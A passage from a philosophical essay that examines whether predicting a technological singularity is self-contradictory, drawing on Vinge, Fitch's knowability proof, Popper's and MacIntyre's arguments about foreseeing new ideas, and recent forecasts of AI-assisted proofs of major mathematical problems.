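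Taken literally, the formula implies that about thirteen more events as important as the Industrial Revolution will happen between two years before its singular date and one day before it. Korotayev doesn't believe this. He interprets the singular point as a sign of an inflection, where an accelerating process starts to slow down. His main evidence is population, which followed the same kind of curve until its growth began to slow, decades before that curve's singular date. He thinks technological development has begun to slow as well. Whether it has is a factual question, and we can't answer it with a list of milestones that ends around 2000.

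It is also doubtful that the curve describes history at all. The constant of about 2 in the formula means that each milestone comes roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029. Suppose a man of forty lists the turning points of his life. He was born forty years ago, left home twenty years ago, married ten years ago, became a father five years ago, moved house two and a half years ago, and so on down to a trip to the dentist last week. His list fits a formula of the same kind, with a singular point today, but this doesn't mean that events in his life are about to become infinitely frequent. The pattern appears because he remembers recent events better, and so includes smaller ones as he approaches the present.

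Korotayev writes that he too had serious doubts about how Modis had chosen and dated his milestones. A second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, persuaded him to take the pattern seriously. It used none of the same sources and gave a singular date of 2027. This is some evidence that Modis didn't produce the pattern by an odd choice of sources. But both men drew up their lists in the early 2000s, and if each included more detail as he approached his own time, their singular dates would be close together whatever had happened in history.

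### What follows when a model fails

These examples suggest a general objection to the idea of a singularity:

1. A mathematical singularity is a feature of a formula, not of the thing that the formula describes.
2. When a formula for something real goes to infinity, the right conclusion is that the formula has stopped being accurate.
3. So a singularity in a formula for technological progress would show only that the formula fails. It would not show that there will be a singularity in history.

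Premise 2 is very plausible. In the simplest formula for water going down a plughole, the water's speed is a constant divided by its distance from the centre, which would make the speed infinite at the centre. The real speed stays finite because of effects that the formula leaves out and that matter near the centre, just as von Foerster's formula left out the possibility that people would want smaller families.

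The objection therefore works against anyone who predicts a break in history from the shape of a curve. The doomsday formula matched two thousand years of estimates and then about three decades of new data, a better record than most curves in futurism have, but its singular date passed without incident. A forecaster who expects something momentous in 2029 needs a reason besides a curve that becomes vertical in that year.

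But the objection doesn't show that the idea of a technological singularity is incoherent. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that matter at the centre of a black hole becomes infinitely dense. Physicists generally take this to mean that the theory is incomplete and that they need a better one to describe the centre. They don't conclude that general relativity contradicts itself or that black holes don't exist, and they still use the theory elsewhere. Similarly, machines more intelligent than people could exist even if every formula anyone has used to predict them breaks down.

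Vinge took his metaphor of a failing model from general relativity, but in 1998 he told three of Hanson's commentators that he did not mean anything would become infinite. The objection therefore doesn't apply to him, because it assumes that people who predict a singularity are predicting an infinite quantity. A simple model can fail while every quantity stays finite. For example, someone who watches a kettle for five minutes and extends the trend will expect the water to be at 120 °C after ten minutes, but the water stops getting hotter once it boils at about 100 °C.

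Vinge's metaphor is loose, though. Physicists can work out from their equations for gravity where those equations fail, but Vinge had no equation for history. The model he expected to fail seems to be the ordinary habit of extending present trends into the future while assuming that people will remain the most intelligent beings around. It is hard to say exactly when such a model has failed, or how badly.

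A forecast that the speed of machines will become infinite on some date is false, because physical limits prevent it. But it is not a logical contradiction, since the mathematics is consistent and we can describe a universe without those limits. A forecaster would contradict himself only if he also made a claim that ruled out infinity, such as that growth will always be exponential. Kurzweil avoids this by saying that growth rates will be extremely large but finite.

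The complaint against Vinge and Kurzweil is therefore only that "singularity" is a misnomer, and it is fairly mild, since mathematicians also use the word for a corner in a graph. Vinge largely agreed with it. When Peter McCluskey, another of the commentators, raised it in 1998, Vinge replied that the suggestion of something becoming infinite was probably "the greatest weakness of the tag". He liked "the transcendence" as an alternative but worried that it sounded religious, and he kept using "singularity" in his later talks.

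## Whether one can know that the future cannot be known

The distinguishing feature of Vinge's singularity is that nobody can predict what lies beyond it, since he did not expect anything to become infinite. Whether anyone could know that the future is unpredictable depends on what "unpredictable" means.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who commented in Hanson's 1998 symposium, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable." Few events are as certain as tomorrow's sunrise, so he counted the future as somewhat predictable whenever people can judge some possibilities more likely than others. For example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but people knew enough beforehand to give Clinton a very high probability of winning, so Nielsen considered the result fairly predictable.

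The bit is a convenient unit of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, a forecaster might ask three questions about the world ten years after a singularity: whether machines will do most of the science, whether there will be more people than there are today, and whether people will still use money. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. If she gives each set a probability of 1/8, she has three bits of uncertainty. If she then learns that machines will do most of the science, she can rule out four of the sets and has two bits left.

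She may only be fairly sure of an answer. If p is the probability that she is right, her uncertainty about that question is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Consider again the forecaster who expects her accuracy to drop from 80 to 55 per cent for the years after a singularity. If the three answers don't depend on one another, her uncertainty is as follows:

| Forecast | Chance of being right on each question | Uncertainty about all three |
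|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ten-year forecast | 80% | 2.17 bits |
| Ten years after a singularity | 55% | 2.98 bits |
| No idea at all | 50% | 3 bits |

Weak unforeseeability is the difference between the first two rows. Strong unforeseeability requires the last row to apply to every question anyone could ask, not only these three.

Taken literally, that is impossible. A forecaster who gives each of the eight outcomes a probability of 1/8 is 7/8 sure that any particular one won't happen, which is a fairly confident prediction. If she tried to be undecided about each outcome separately, by giving each a probability of 1/2, her probabilities would add up to four instead of one. Similarly, in a lottery where a million tickets have equal chances, anyone can predict that a given ticket will lose, even though nobody can predict the winner.

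A defender of strong unforeseeability can reply that people who know nothing shouldn't assign any probabilities, even equal ones. A referee who has tested a coin and a spectator who has never seen it may both say "fifty-fifty", but only the referee has grounds for saying so. On this reading, strong unforeseeability is the claim that nobody has grounds for assigning any probability to what follows the singularity. This avoids the arithmetic of equal probabilities, but it is a very sweeping claim.

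### Not knowing and not being able to know

Bostrom made a similar point in his comment for the symposium. He wrote that strong unforeseeability means not only that people don't know much about the world after the singularity but that "such knowledge cannot be had". A traveller who hasn't looked at the timetable doesn't know when the last train leaves, but he can find out. His ignorance doesn't prove that he can't; we would have to show that no timetable, railway employee or website could help him.

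Nielsen had a good example of a question that could have been answered long before it was. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only elementary facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. For more than fifty years, then, physicists could have firmly predicted that no future machine would do this, however clever its designers, but nobody had. A physicist who said in 1970 that nobody could know whether such a device was possible would have been wrong, because the known facts were enough to settle the question.

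He used this example against two assumptions he found in Vinge's idea. The "incomprehensibility hypothesis" is that if machines come to dominate every area in which human superiority used to matter, people won't be able to make predictions beyond that point. (The name is slightly misleading because, as Nielsen noted, people can understand something they can't predict, such as a roulette wheel.) The "defeatist hypothesis" is that technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict. Nielsen thought both far too pessimistic. People can still work out what physics forbids, even if the machines can do everything it allows.

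Vinge accepted part of this. He recalled suggesting somewhere, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach. Vinge's suggestion was a prediction about the world after the singularity, and Nielsen used physics to correct it, so it is hard to maintain that nobody can know anything about that world. But Nielsen admitted that physical limits are arguably not the most interesting part of the future, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about its politics or economics.

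Bostrom also objected to making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because he thought it tended to create a mental block. Oddly, the definition also makes whether a singularity happens depend on whether anyone predicts it. If two worlds had the same machines and the same history, except that someone in one of them worked out the main consequences a year early, only the other world would have a singularity. Predicting an event doesn't usually change what it is, and eclipses were still eclipses after astronomers learned to predict them. Chalmers avoids the problem by defining the singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, without mentioning prediction.

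Some ordinary terms depend on what people know. A party is only a surprise party if the guest of honour hasn't heard about it. So a definition of the singularity can legitimately include unpredictability, but forecasters then have more to prove. To know that a singularity is coming, they have to know both that certain machines are coming and that nobody will work out the consequences beforehand.

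### Two claims about ignorance

Could anyone know that? It depends on how much ignorance the forecaster is claiming. Let F(q) mean that people can now foresee that q is true, and assume that people can only foresee what is true. (A confident prediction that turns out false was not foresight.) Then compare these claims about the period after the singularity:

- M: There is some truth q about the later period for which F(q) is false.
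- S: For every truth q about the later period, F(q) is false.

People can foresee M without contradiction. A year after the singularity, the number of people alive will be either odd or even. (If there are none, it is even.) Nobody can foresee which. Either way, there will be a truth about the later period that people can't foresee now, so M is true. Anyone can follow this reasoning today, so F(M) is also true. This doesn't conflict with M, because M only requires that some truths be unforeseeable, and M needn't be one of them.

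Knowing M can be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* says that in the surprise examination, the teacher's announcement turns mere ignorance into "action-guiding awareness of ignorance". Pupils who hear the announcement still don't know the day of the exam, but they can revise for it, whereas a pupil who missed the announcement doesn't know that there will be an exam.

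People can also foresee large changes without foreseeing what they will be. A man returning to his home town after forty years may have good reason to expect that he won't recognise it, even though he can't say which buildings have gone. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, reasoned this way about the singularity. He multiplied three probabilities: that computers with at least human intelligence would exist within a hundred years, that they would then rapidly make themselves far more intelligent, and that this would make the world "utterly unrecognizable". His lowest reasonable values were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which give 0.2 per cent, and his highest were 0.9 for each, which give about 73 per cent. Anyone who accepts a figure in this wide range has a view about how likely the world is to become unrecognizable, without knowing what it would be like.

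S is in more trouble:

1. Suppose that people can foresee S.
2. People can only foresee what is true, so S is true.
3. S is itself a truth about the later period.
4. So, because S is true, people can't foresee S.
5. This contradicts step 1, so people can't foresee S after all.

The argument proves that nobody can know S beforehand, if S counts as a truth about the later period. It does not prove that S is false, because there could be a future about which people can foresee nothing, including the fact that they can foresee nothing about it.

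Socrates had the same difficulty. People still praise him for knowing that he knew nothing, but if he knew that, he knew something. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he could be consistent if he merely believed that he knew nothing. It also reports that the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus condemned people who asserted that there is no knowledge, because he thought that anyone who asserts something expresses the belief that he knows it. Sextus objected to their asserting the claim, not to the claim itself.

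A forecaster could likewise offer S as a guess. Vinge came close to this in 1998 when he described the unknowability of superhumans as his "claim (conjecture)". But guessing avoids the problem only if the forecaster has no good reason for the guess. Suppose we weaken S to the claim that people have no good reason to expect anything in particular about the later period. Good evidence for this claim would give people good reason to expect something about that period, namely that it will be one about which they had no reason to expect anything. The evidence would therefore make the claim false. If the forecaster has no such evidence or other good reason, nobody else has any reason to share the guess.

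S is less paradoxical, though, than the sentence "Nobody knows that this sentence is true." If somebody knew that sentence to be true, it would be true, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it. But we have just proved exactly what the sentence states, so it seems that we know it after all. We can't prove S in the same way. We can prove that people can't foresee S, but S concerns every truth about the later period, and showing that one of them is unforeseeable doesn't show that the rest are.

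### Whether S is about the later period

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, because S might be a truth about the present. "Nobody in the office knows what is in the parcel" is about the people in the office, who can know it without knowing anything about the contents. If S is similarly about what people can do now, it doesn't apply to itself, and they may be able to know it.

However, the office staff know that nobody knows because the parcel arrived sealed, which is a fact about the outside. The usual reason for believing S is that the minds in charge after the singularity will be far superior to ours, and that is a fact about the contents. Anyone who accepts S has to give up this reason, since S implies that nobody can foresee it. A defender of S therefore needs a reason that concerns only the present, such as a proof that people can't predict discoveries they haven't made. (The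 philosopher Karl Popper offered an argument of that kind.)

There is also an easy way to make S nearly true. In a 1952 discussion of the surprise examination, the metaphysician Paul Weiss argued that a prediction about someone's free choice isn't true until it comes true. Since people can only know what is true, nobody could know such a prediction beforehand. If Weiss was right and the machines choose freely, people can't foresee what the machines will choose. But by the same reasoning, they can't foresee what the canteen manager will choose to serve next Tuesday, so this gives no reason to think a singularity is special.

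### Fitch's proof

A short proof in logic clarifies what people can and can't know about their own ignorance. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, having learned it from an anonymous referee in 1945. The referee was the logician Alonzo Church, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002).

Suppose that Cleopatra sneezed on her tenth birthday and that nobody ever knows this. Could anybody know both facts together?

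1. Suppose somebody knows that Cleopatra sneezed that day and that nobody ever knows she did.
2. A person who knows two things together knows each of them. So this person knows that Cleopatra sneezed.
3. The person also knows that nobody ever knows she sneezed. Since people can only know what is true, nobody ever knows it.
4. So somebody knows that she sneezed and nobody does, which is a contradiction.

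So nobody could know the two facts together, though both are true. The same goes for any truth that nobody ever knows, so if there are unknown truths, there are also unknowable ones. Philosophers have argued about the proof mainly because some of them want to say that every truth is knowable, and the proof seems to commit them to saying that every truth is known. Timothy Williamson calls this an embarrassment for their theories, not an affront to common sense. Some philosophers have questioned step 2, but Williamson and others have found versions of the proof that don't need it.

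The philosopher Roy Sorensen called truths of this kind blindspots. *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots* (Dodd 2017) defines a proposition as a blindspot for a person at a time if it is consistent but that person can't know it then. Even so, we can usually know that one of several blindspots is true. For example, either Cleopatra sneezed on her tenth birthday and nobody knows it, or she didn't and nobody knows that. We can know that one of these is true, but not which. This matters for the singularity because M works the same way, with the number of people alive in place of the sneeze.

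It would be unfair to ask believers in the singularity to name one thing that will happen and that nobody can foresee. No one can give an answer and know that it is correct, because anyone who knew that it would happen would have foreseen it. Similarly, there are plenty of facts that people have completely forgotten, but they can't give an example of one.

People who live after the singularity will be able to give examples of events that nobody before it could have foreseen. In a reply to Fitch's proof, the philosopher Dorothy Edgington distinguished knowing something *in* a situation from knowing something *about* it. A historian in 2100 could know, without contradiction, that a certain thing happened in 2060 and that nobody in 2026 could have foreseen it. Edgington applied her distinction to people who might have existed but don't, and critics object that it is unclear how such people could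 have thoughts about our world in particular. This objection doesn't apply to the historian, who can read records from our time, such as newspapers.

Fitch's proof also shows that any future is unforeseeable in some respects. Suppose it will rain in Paris on 1 March 2040 and nobody foresees this. Then "it will rain in Paris that day, and nobody foresees it" is a truth that nobody can foresee. The philosopher Neil Tennant thinks that the proof establishes at most this "structural" kind of unknowability, which follows from logic alone, and that the interesting question is whether there is a more substantial kind. Believers in the singularity need the substantial kind, in which truths are unforeseeable because of something about the machines rather than because of how sentences about ignorance work.

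### The indescribable

Theologians discussed a claim closely related to S long before anyone wrote about machines. In *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine held that God is unspeakable, then noticed that in saying so he had spoken of God. If the unspeakable is what nobody can speak of, then nothing that people call unspeakable is unspeakable. Augustine thought it better to avoid this "opposition of words" by silence than to explain it away, but he also suggested something like an explanation. He wrote that the sound of the Latin word *Deus* conveys no true knowledge of God's nature, yet leads everyone who knows Latin to think of a supreme and eternal being.

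A detective can call an unknown murderer "X" to talk about the murderer without knowing who it is. "The world after the singularity" can work in the same way, as a name for whatever comes next. But this helps forecasters only if they don't also describe that world, as they do when they say that superhuman minds will run it.

Immanuel Kant faced the same objection about what he called things in themselves. He held that people can know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. Critics asked how he could then know that such things exist. The usual defence is that knowing that something exists is different from knowing what it is like. That distinction is reasonable, and it allows people to say that there will be a world after the singularity, but not that this world will be wonderful, terrible or very different from ours.

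In the twentieth century, the philosopher of religion John Hick proposed a more careful rule. He thought that different religions experience the same ultimate reality, which he called the Real, and that human concepts don't apply to it. To avoid Augustine's problem, he distinguished substantial properties, such as being good or personal, from formal ones, such as being something to which our concepts don't apply. He claimed that people can ascribe only formal properties to the Real. Insole (2000), in *Why John Hick cannot, and should not, stay out of the jam pot*, disputes that this distinction avoids the problem.

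*Religious pluralism* raises the different objection that a reality beyond all substantial concepts would have neither of two contradictory properties. It would be neither personal nor not personal, for example, which is hard to make sense of. Strong unforeseeability doesn't have this consequence. After a singularity there will either be money, in the ordinary sense of the word, or not, and the claim is only that nobody can tell which. Not knowing what something is like is much easier to make sense of than something that can't be described, so this objection could succeed against Hick without counting against Vinge.

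The philosopher Graham Priest takes a bolder course. In *Beyond the Limits of Thought* (1995), he argues that when philosophers draw a limit around what people can think or describe, one good argument often puts something outside the limit while another puts the same thing inside it. He concludes that some contradictions are true. To keep this under control, he uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. (In standard logic it does, so a single true contradiction would make everything true.)

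A believer in S could follow Priest and say that people both can and cannot foresee something about the later period. But Priest's conclusion is tempting only when there are good arguments for both halves of the contradiction. Vinge supported the strong claim with an intuition rather than an argument, and it is easier to give up an intuition than to accept a true contradiction.

### Restricting the claim

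Most defenders of unforeseeability would instead follow Hick and restrict the claim, so that people can't foresee any *substantive* truth about the later period, or any *detailed* one. S then doesn't apply to itself, because it contains too little information to count as either.

Tennant responded similarly to Fitch's proof. He proposed that every truth is knowable except those that nobody could know without contradiction. Other philosophers complained that his only reason for the exception was to avoid the proof. Tennant replied that philosophers often restrict a principle to make it clearer, and that the restricted principle is the one worth arguing about. Both sides have a point, and their dispute suggests testing a restriction of S by asking whether anyone who had never heard the objection would have made it.

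"Substantive" does badly on this test if it only means "anything except S". If it has its ordinary meaning, the restriction excludes too much. A forecaster who accepts the restricted claim can't predict that there will be minds far better than ours, because that prediction is as substantive as a statement about the future can be. The claim that the future is unforeseeable then survives only by excluding the forecast that was the reason for making it.

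The word "detailed" is more promising, because it allows forecasters to predict superhuman minds in general terms. But enough broad truths together can give detailed knowledge, as they do in Twenty Questions. Each answer in that game is as broad as possible, a yes or a no, yet if each one halves the possibilities, twenty answers leave one in 1,048,576. Someone who could foresee twenty broad and unrelated truths about the later period would therefore know something very detailed about it. To prevent this, the defender has to limit how much people can foresee in total, and because a limit of so many bits is a matter of degree, the result is the same as weak unforeseeability.

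How detailed a prediction is also has little to do with how hard it is to make. Astronomers predict a total solar eclipse over southern England on 23 September 2090, and they can time it to within a few minutes. It is much harder to predict whether anyone will be in England to see it, although that question is much less detailed.

The defender will answer that eclipses are irrelevant because superhuman minds don't cause them. This suggests a better restriction, that people can't foresee anything that depends on the decisions of minds far superior to theirs. It passes the test because those decisions are the supposed obstacle to prediction, so someone who had never worried about self-defeat could still draw the line there. The restricted claim also doesn't obviously apply to itself, because how much people can foresee now doesn't depend on what those minds later decide.

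But the claim no longer rules out all knowledge of the future. People could still foresee that no machine will copy an unknown quantum state, and they could foresee the eclipse if they had reason to think that nobody would move the moon. They could also foresee that superhuman minds will exist, as long as people and ordinary machines create them. Vinge would have to drop "completely unknowable", though Hanson wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally.

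The restricted claim is coherent, but it may be false. Bostrom thought that people could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected that if several independent superintelligences competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. These predictions are about what such minds would decide to do, so the claim is false if even one of them is well founded.

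## Predicting ideas that nobody has had yet

People who say that the future is unforeseeable need a reason that doesn't depend on foreseeing it. Popper offered one in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the view that history follows laws or patterns from which social scientists can forecast its course, as Marxists hoped to do. He argued against it in the preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
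2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history by those methods.

Premise 1 is easy to accept. A forecast of twentieth-century warfare that left out nuclear physics would have missed the century's most important weapon. Premise 2 is more interesting, and Popper thought it nearly obvious that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". An article in Mises Wire explains that if people could predict a piece of future knowledge, they would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?* applies this to the internet. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

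Popper meant his conclusion more narrowly than step 3 suggests. He thought economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions, and he ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. For instance, no likely discovery will give the world more seventy-year-olds in 2060 than it has thirty-six-year-olds today.

### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold the argument as a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is "itself conceptually incoherent". If he is right and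 a singularity depends on radically new concepts, forecasting a singularity looks incoherent too.

MacIntyre's story works because his forecaster names the invention. Suppose a burglar knows that Ann will learn tomorrow that the code to the office safe is 4471. He then already knows the code, because people can only learn what is true (a rule that Fitch's proof also uses). But if he knows only that Ann will learn the code tomorrow, because he has seen the appointment in her manager's diary, he doesn't know any of the digits.

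The Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. The invention of the wheel would have proved him right. MacIntyre could fairly reply that this is not a prediction of the wheel, but it is still a prediction that someone will have a new idea, and the forecaster can make it without having the idea himself.

However, people can foresee a solution only if they can already state the problem. Nobody in the Stone Age could have predicted that programmers would learn to stop computer viruses. People also need some reason to think that the problem has a solution. Alchemists could clearly state their goal of turning lead into gold, but for centuries they wrongly expected chemistry to achieve it.

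Popper also claimed that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Here too, predicting a result is different from predicting when it will arrive. A computer can't display the answer to a calculation before working it out, but it can often display how many minutes are left.

### Prophecies and dates

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch, who largely shares Popper's view of knowledge, distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from prophecies, which would require knowledge that nobody can have yet. He recalls an old argument that colour television could not last, because the picture tubes of the time needed the rare element europium to produce red and the known reserves would run out. The argument was a prophecy because it depended on nobody inventing another way to produce red.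 People have since invented other ways, and televisions no longer use picture tubes.

Forecasters can therefore go wrong by assuming that an idea won't come, as well as by assuming that it will.

Popper's argument can help a believer in the singularity. Nobody has invented the things that superhuman machines would invent, so nobody can now say what those inventions would be. If they came fast and changed a great deal, people could describe very little of the resulting world beforehand.

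But nobody has made the inventions that would lead up to a singularity either, so the same argument seems to count against anyone who gives a date for it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this objection to Kurzweil, who had given the date as 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that faster hardware would not be enough. Machines would also need the right software, and people would need a deep scientific understanding of how thinking works before they could write it. That understanding depends on conceptual breakthroughs, which "don't arrive when predicted", so nobody can tell when it will come by extending a smooth curve of improving computers. They added that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to take the next step.

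Allen and Greaves make a good point about breakthroughs, but they don't apply it consistently. Their claim that the singularity would be "a very long time coming" is also a prediction about when breakthroughs will arrive. If nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, nobody can rule one out next year. The complexity brake is meant to supply the missing reason to expect a long wait. However, as AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) points out, it is hard to infer that the singularity won't arrive by a particular date from the qualitative claim that progress is slow and has a long way to go.

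They also said the missing idea would have to be a theory of cognition. That predicts the content of a future discovery, and MacIntyre's story shows why such predictions are risky. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected within days that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they don't understand. AI companies have since taken a different route from the one he described, training language models on huge amounts of text. The models now prove famous theorems, and their makers did not first need to work out how the brain thinks.

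Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, answered by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict where one molecule will go, but the pressure and temperature of the whole gas are very predictable. Similarly, he said, no single project is predictable, but overall measures such as the price of computing follow smooth paths. His case was strong for computer chips, because for decades engineers correctly expected the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, although nobody yet knew how to make the later chips.

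A gas is predictable because it has so many molecules that no single one matters much. Chips likewise improved through thousands of separate inventions, so a setback in one laboratory made little difference. If a singularity needed one particular idea, the average behaviour of inventors would be a much less useful guide, just as a couple can't predict when their baby will arrive from the number of births expected in their country next year. Whether a singularity needs one great idea or thousands of modest ones also depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

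### A proof that people expected later

The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of how much people can foresee about an idea they don't have. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

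Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to turn out true. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* asked what the answer would be if anyone settled the matter by 2100, and 63 forecasters together gave "true" a 92 per cent chance. Predicting that result didn't mean they had a proof, which would have won a million-dollar prize. They had good evidence, since computers had checked more than ten trillion of the zeros, but such checks don't prove the hypothesis or suggest how to prove it.

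Nobody seems to have foreseen the proof itself. In February 2026 *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a long paper on the problem's history and prospects, set out one possible route and listed the remaining steps. Alpöge's proof derives instead from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that settles a related problem. Stepanov's method uses functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the effect with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain would have √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge wrote in a letter that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

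His timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anthropic had just asked Claude to attempt it, and Claude had found something else instead. MacIntyre's argument implies that anyone who could have described the chain of theta lifts that month would have been well on the way to a proof.

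People could forecast the date, but most of their forecasts were bad. In 2025, the median date that Metaculus users gave for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis was April 2044, with a one-in-four chance of it coming before the middle of 2030, according to a list of forecasts that accompanies another question on the site, *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026. It had moved to 2035 by the week of the announcement, and he thinks that up-to-date forecasters expected a proof somewhat sooner than that, but still well after 2026. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that about a month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050.

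A forecast about another famous problem was much more accurate. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as is the Riemann hypothesis. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the seven, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it in September 2026, about twenty months later. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve it, and he may have been lucky. He also knew what his own researchers were trying. But he predicted roughly when the problem would be solved without having the solution himself.

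In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to. He put it at 40 per cent by 2030 and 80 per cent by 2040. He relied on Hassabis's remark, the general pace of AI and the prize's rules, and used no mathematical ideas about any of the problems. He put only 2 per cent on 2027 because the prize committee waits at least two years after a solution is published. That figure still looks right, even though two of the problems were solved in 2026.

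The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the same institute, were more cautious, with medians of 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Some of those who gave low figures argued that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs". They were probably right, but it doesn't follow that the breakthroughs would take a long time. Allen and Greaves had made the same mistake of concluding that breakthroughs won't come soon because nobody can say when they will.

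The Riemann hypothesis may make forecasters look worse than they are. People are discussing the forecasts for it because the proof came earlier than predicted. Hardly anyone writes about the forecasts for problems that were predicted to be solved by now but are still open.

### Whether, when and how

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested different kinds of foresight separately. They wrote 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances made between January 2024 and March 2026, and put them to six language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, was the best at identifying methods. It picked the correct method behind an advance from four options 79 per cent of the time. But it was right 49 per cent of the time about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which is no better than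 chance. The dates it predicted were on average nine and a half months too late.

These results are weak evidence that the content of a discovery is easier to foresee than its existence. A multiple-choice question already contains a description of the right method, so the person who wrote it has done what MacIntyre's forecaster did when he explained the wheel. When the models had to propose a method themselves, GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what the scientists had done. The yes-or-no questions were also far more specific than "Will anyone solve this problem?" One asked whether researchers would show that drugs acting in a particular way on an opioid receptor strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening certain side effects.

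The late dates may partly reflect how the test was built. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a model could guess years too late but had little room to guess too early. Even an unbiased forecaster would tend to look late on such a test.

We can now restate the charge of self-contradiction in terms of new ideas:

1. A singularity depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.
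2. Nobody can foresee such inventions.
3. So anyone who forecasts a singularity claims to foresee something that nobody can foresee.

Premise 2 is true if it means that nobody can describe a radically new idea before anyone has had it, but false if it means that nobody can foresee that somebody will solve a given problem. Forecasting when a problem will be solved is also logically possible, though accuracy varies. Such forecasts are often poor because the time a problem takes depends partly on what the solution turns out to be. Alpöge wrote that the proof contained far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student.

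A person can consistently say that machines will probably surpass people by about 2045, that he doesn't know which ideas will make this possible, and that he can't describe what the machines will then invent. He may be wrong about 2045, but he hasn't contradicted himself. He can even add that the machines will cure ageing, since that names a problem without describing the cure, although he then needs to give a reason to think a cure is possible. He would contradict himself if he said that nobody can know what the machines will invent and then explained how their cure for ageing would work.

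### Ordinary history

Popper was writing about ordinary history. If his argument shows that no one can foresee the world after a singularity, it also shows that no one in 1957 could have foreseen the world of 2026, because they lacked the ideas that shaped it. Every age would then have a limit on how far ahead it could foresee, and a singularity could differ from the rest of history only in how close that limit was.

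The difference could still be very large. Suppose that detailed forecasts of daily life become useless after a hundred important new ideas. If people have five a year, forecasts last for twenty years. If machines have five hundred a year, forecasts last for about ten weeks. This would be a serious problem for a government that plans its railways twenty years ahead, but governments already face the same kind of problem. In both cases the forecasts fail gradually as new ideas accumulate, and people can still foresee whatever doesn't depend on those ideas.

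Popper's argument supports weak unforeseeability but not the strong kind. Vinge made the stronger claim that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress. Popper's argument can't establish that, because it applies in the same way whoever has the new ideas. A difference in kind would have to come from the minds that have them.

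## Predicting minds more capable than our own

The usual argument that superhuman minds would make the future different in kind starts from what it takes to predict a mind:

1. To predict exactly what a mind will do, a person must be at least as capable as that mind.
2. A superintelligence is more capable than any person.
3. So nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence will do.
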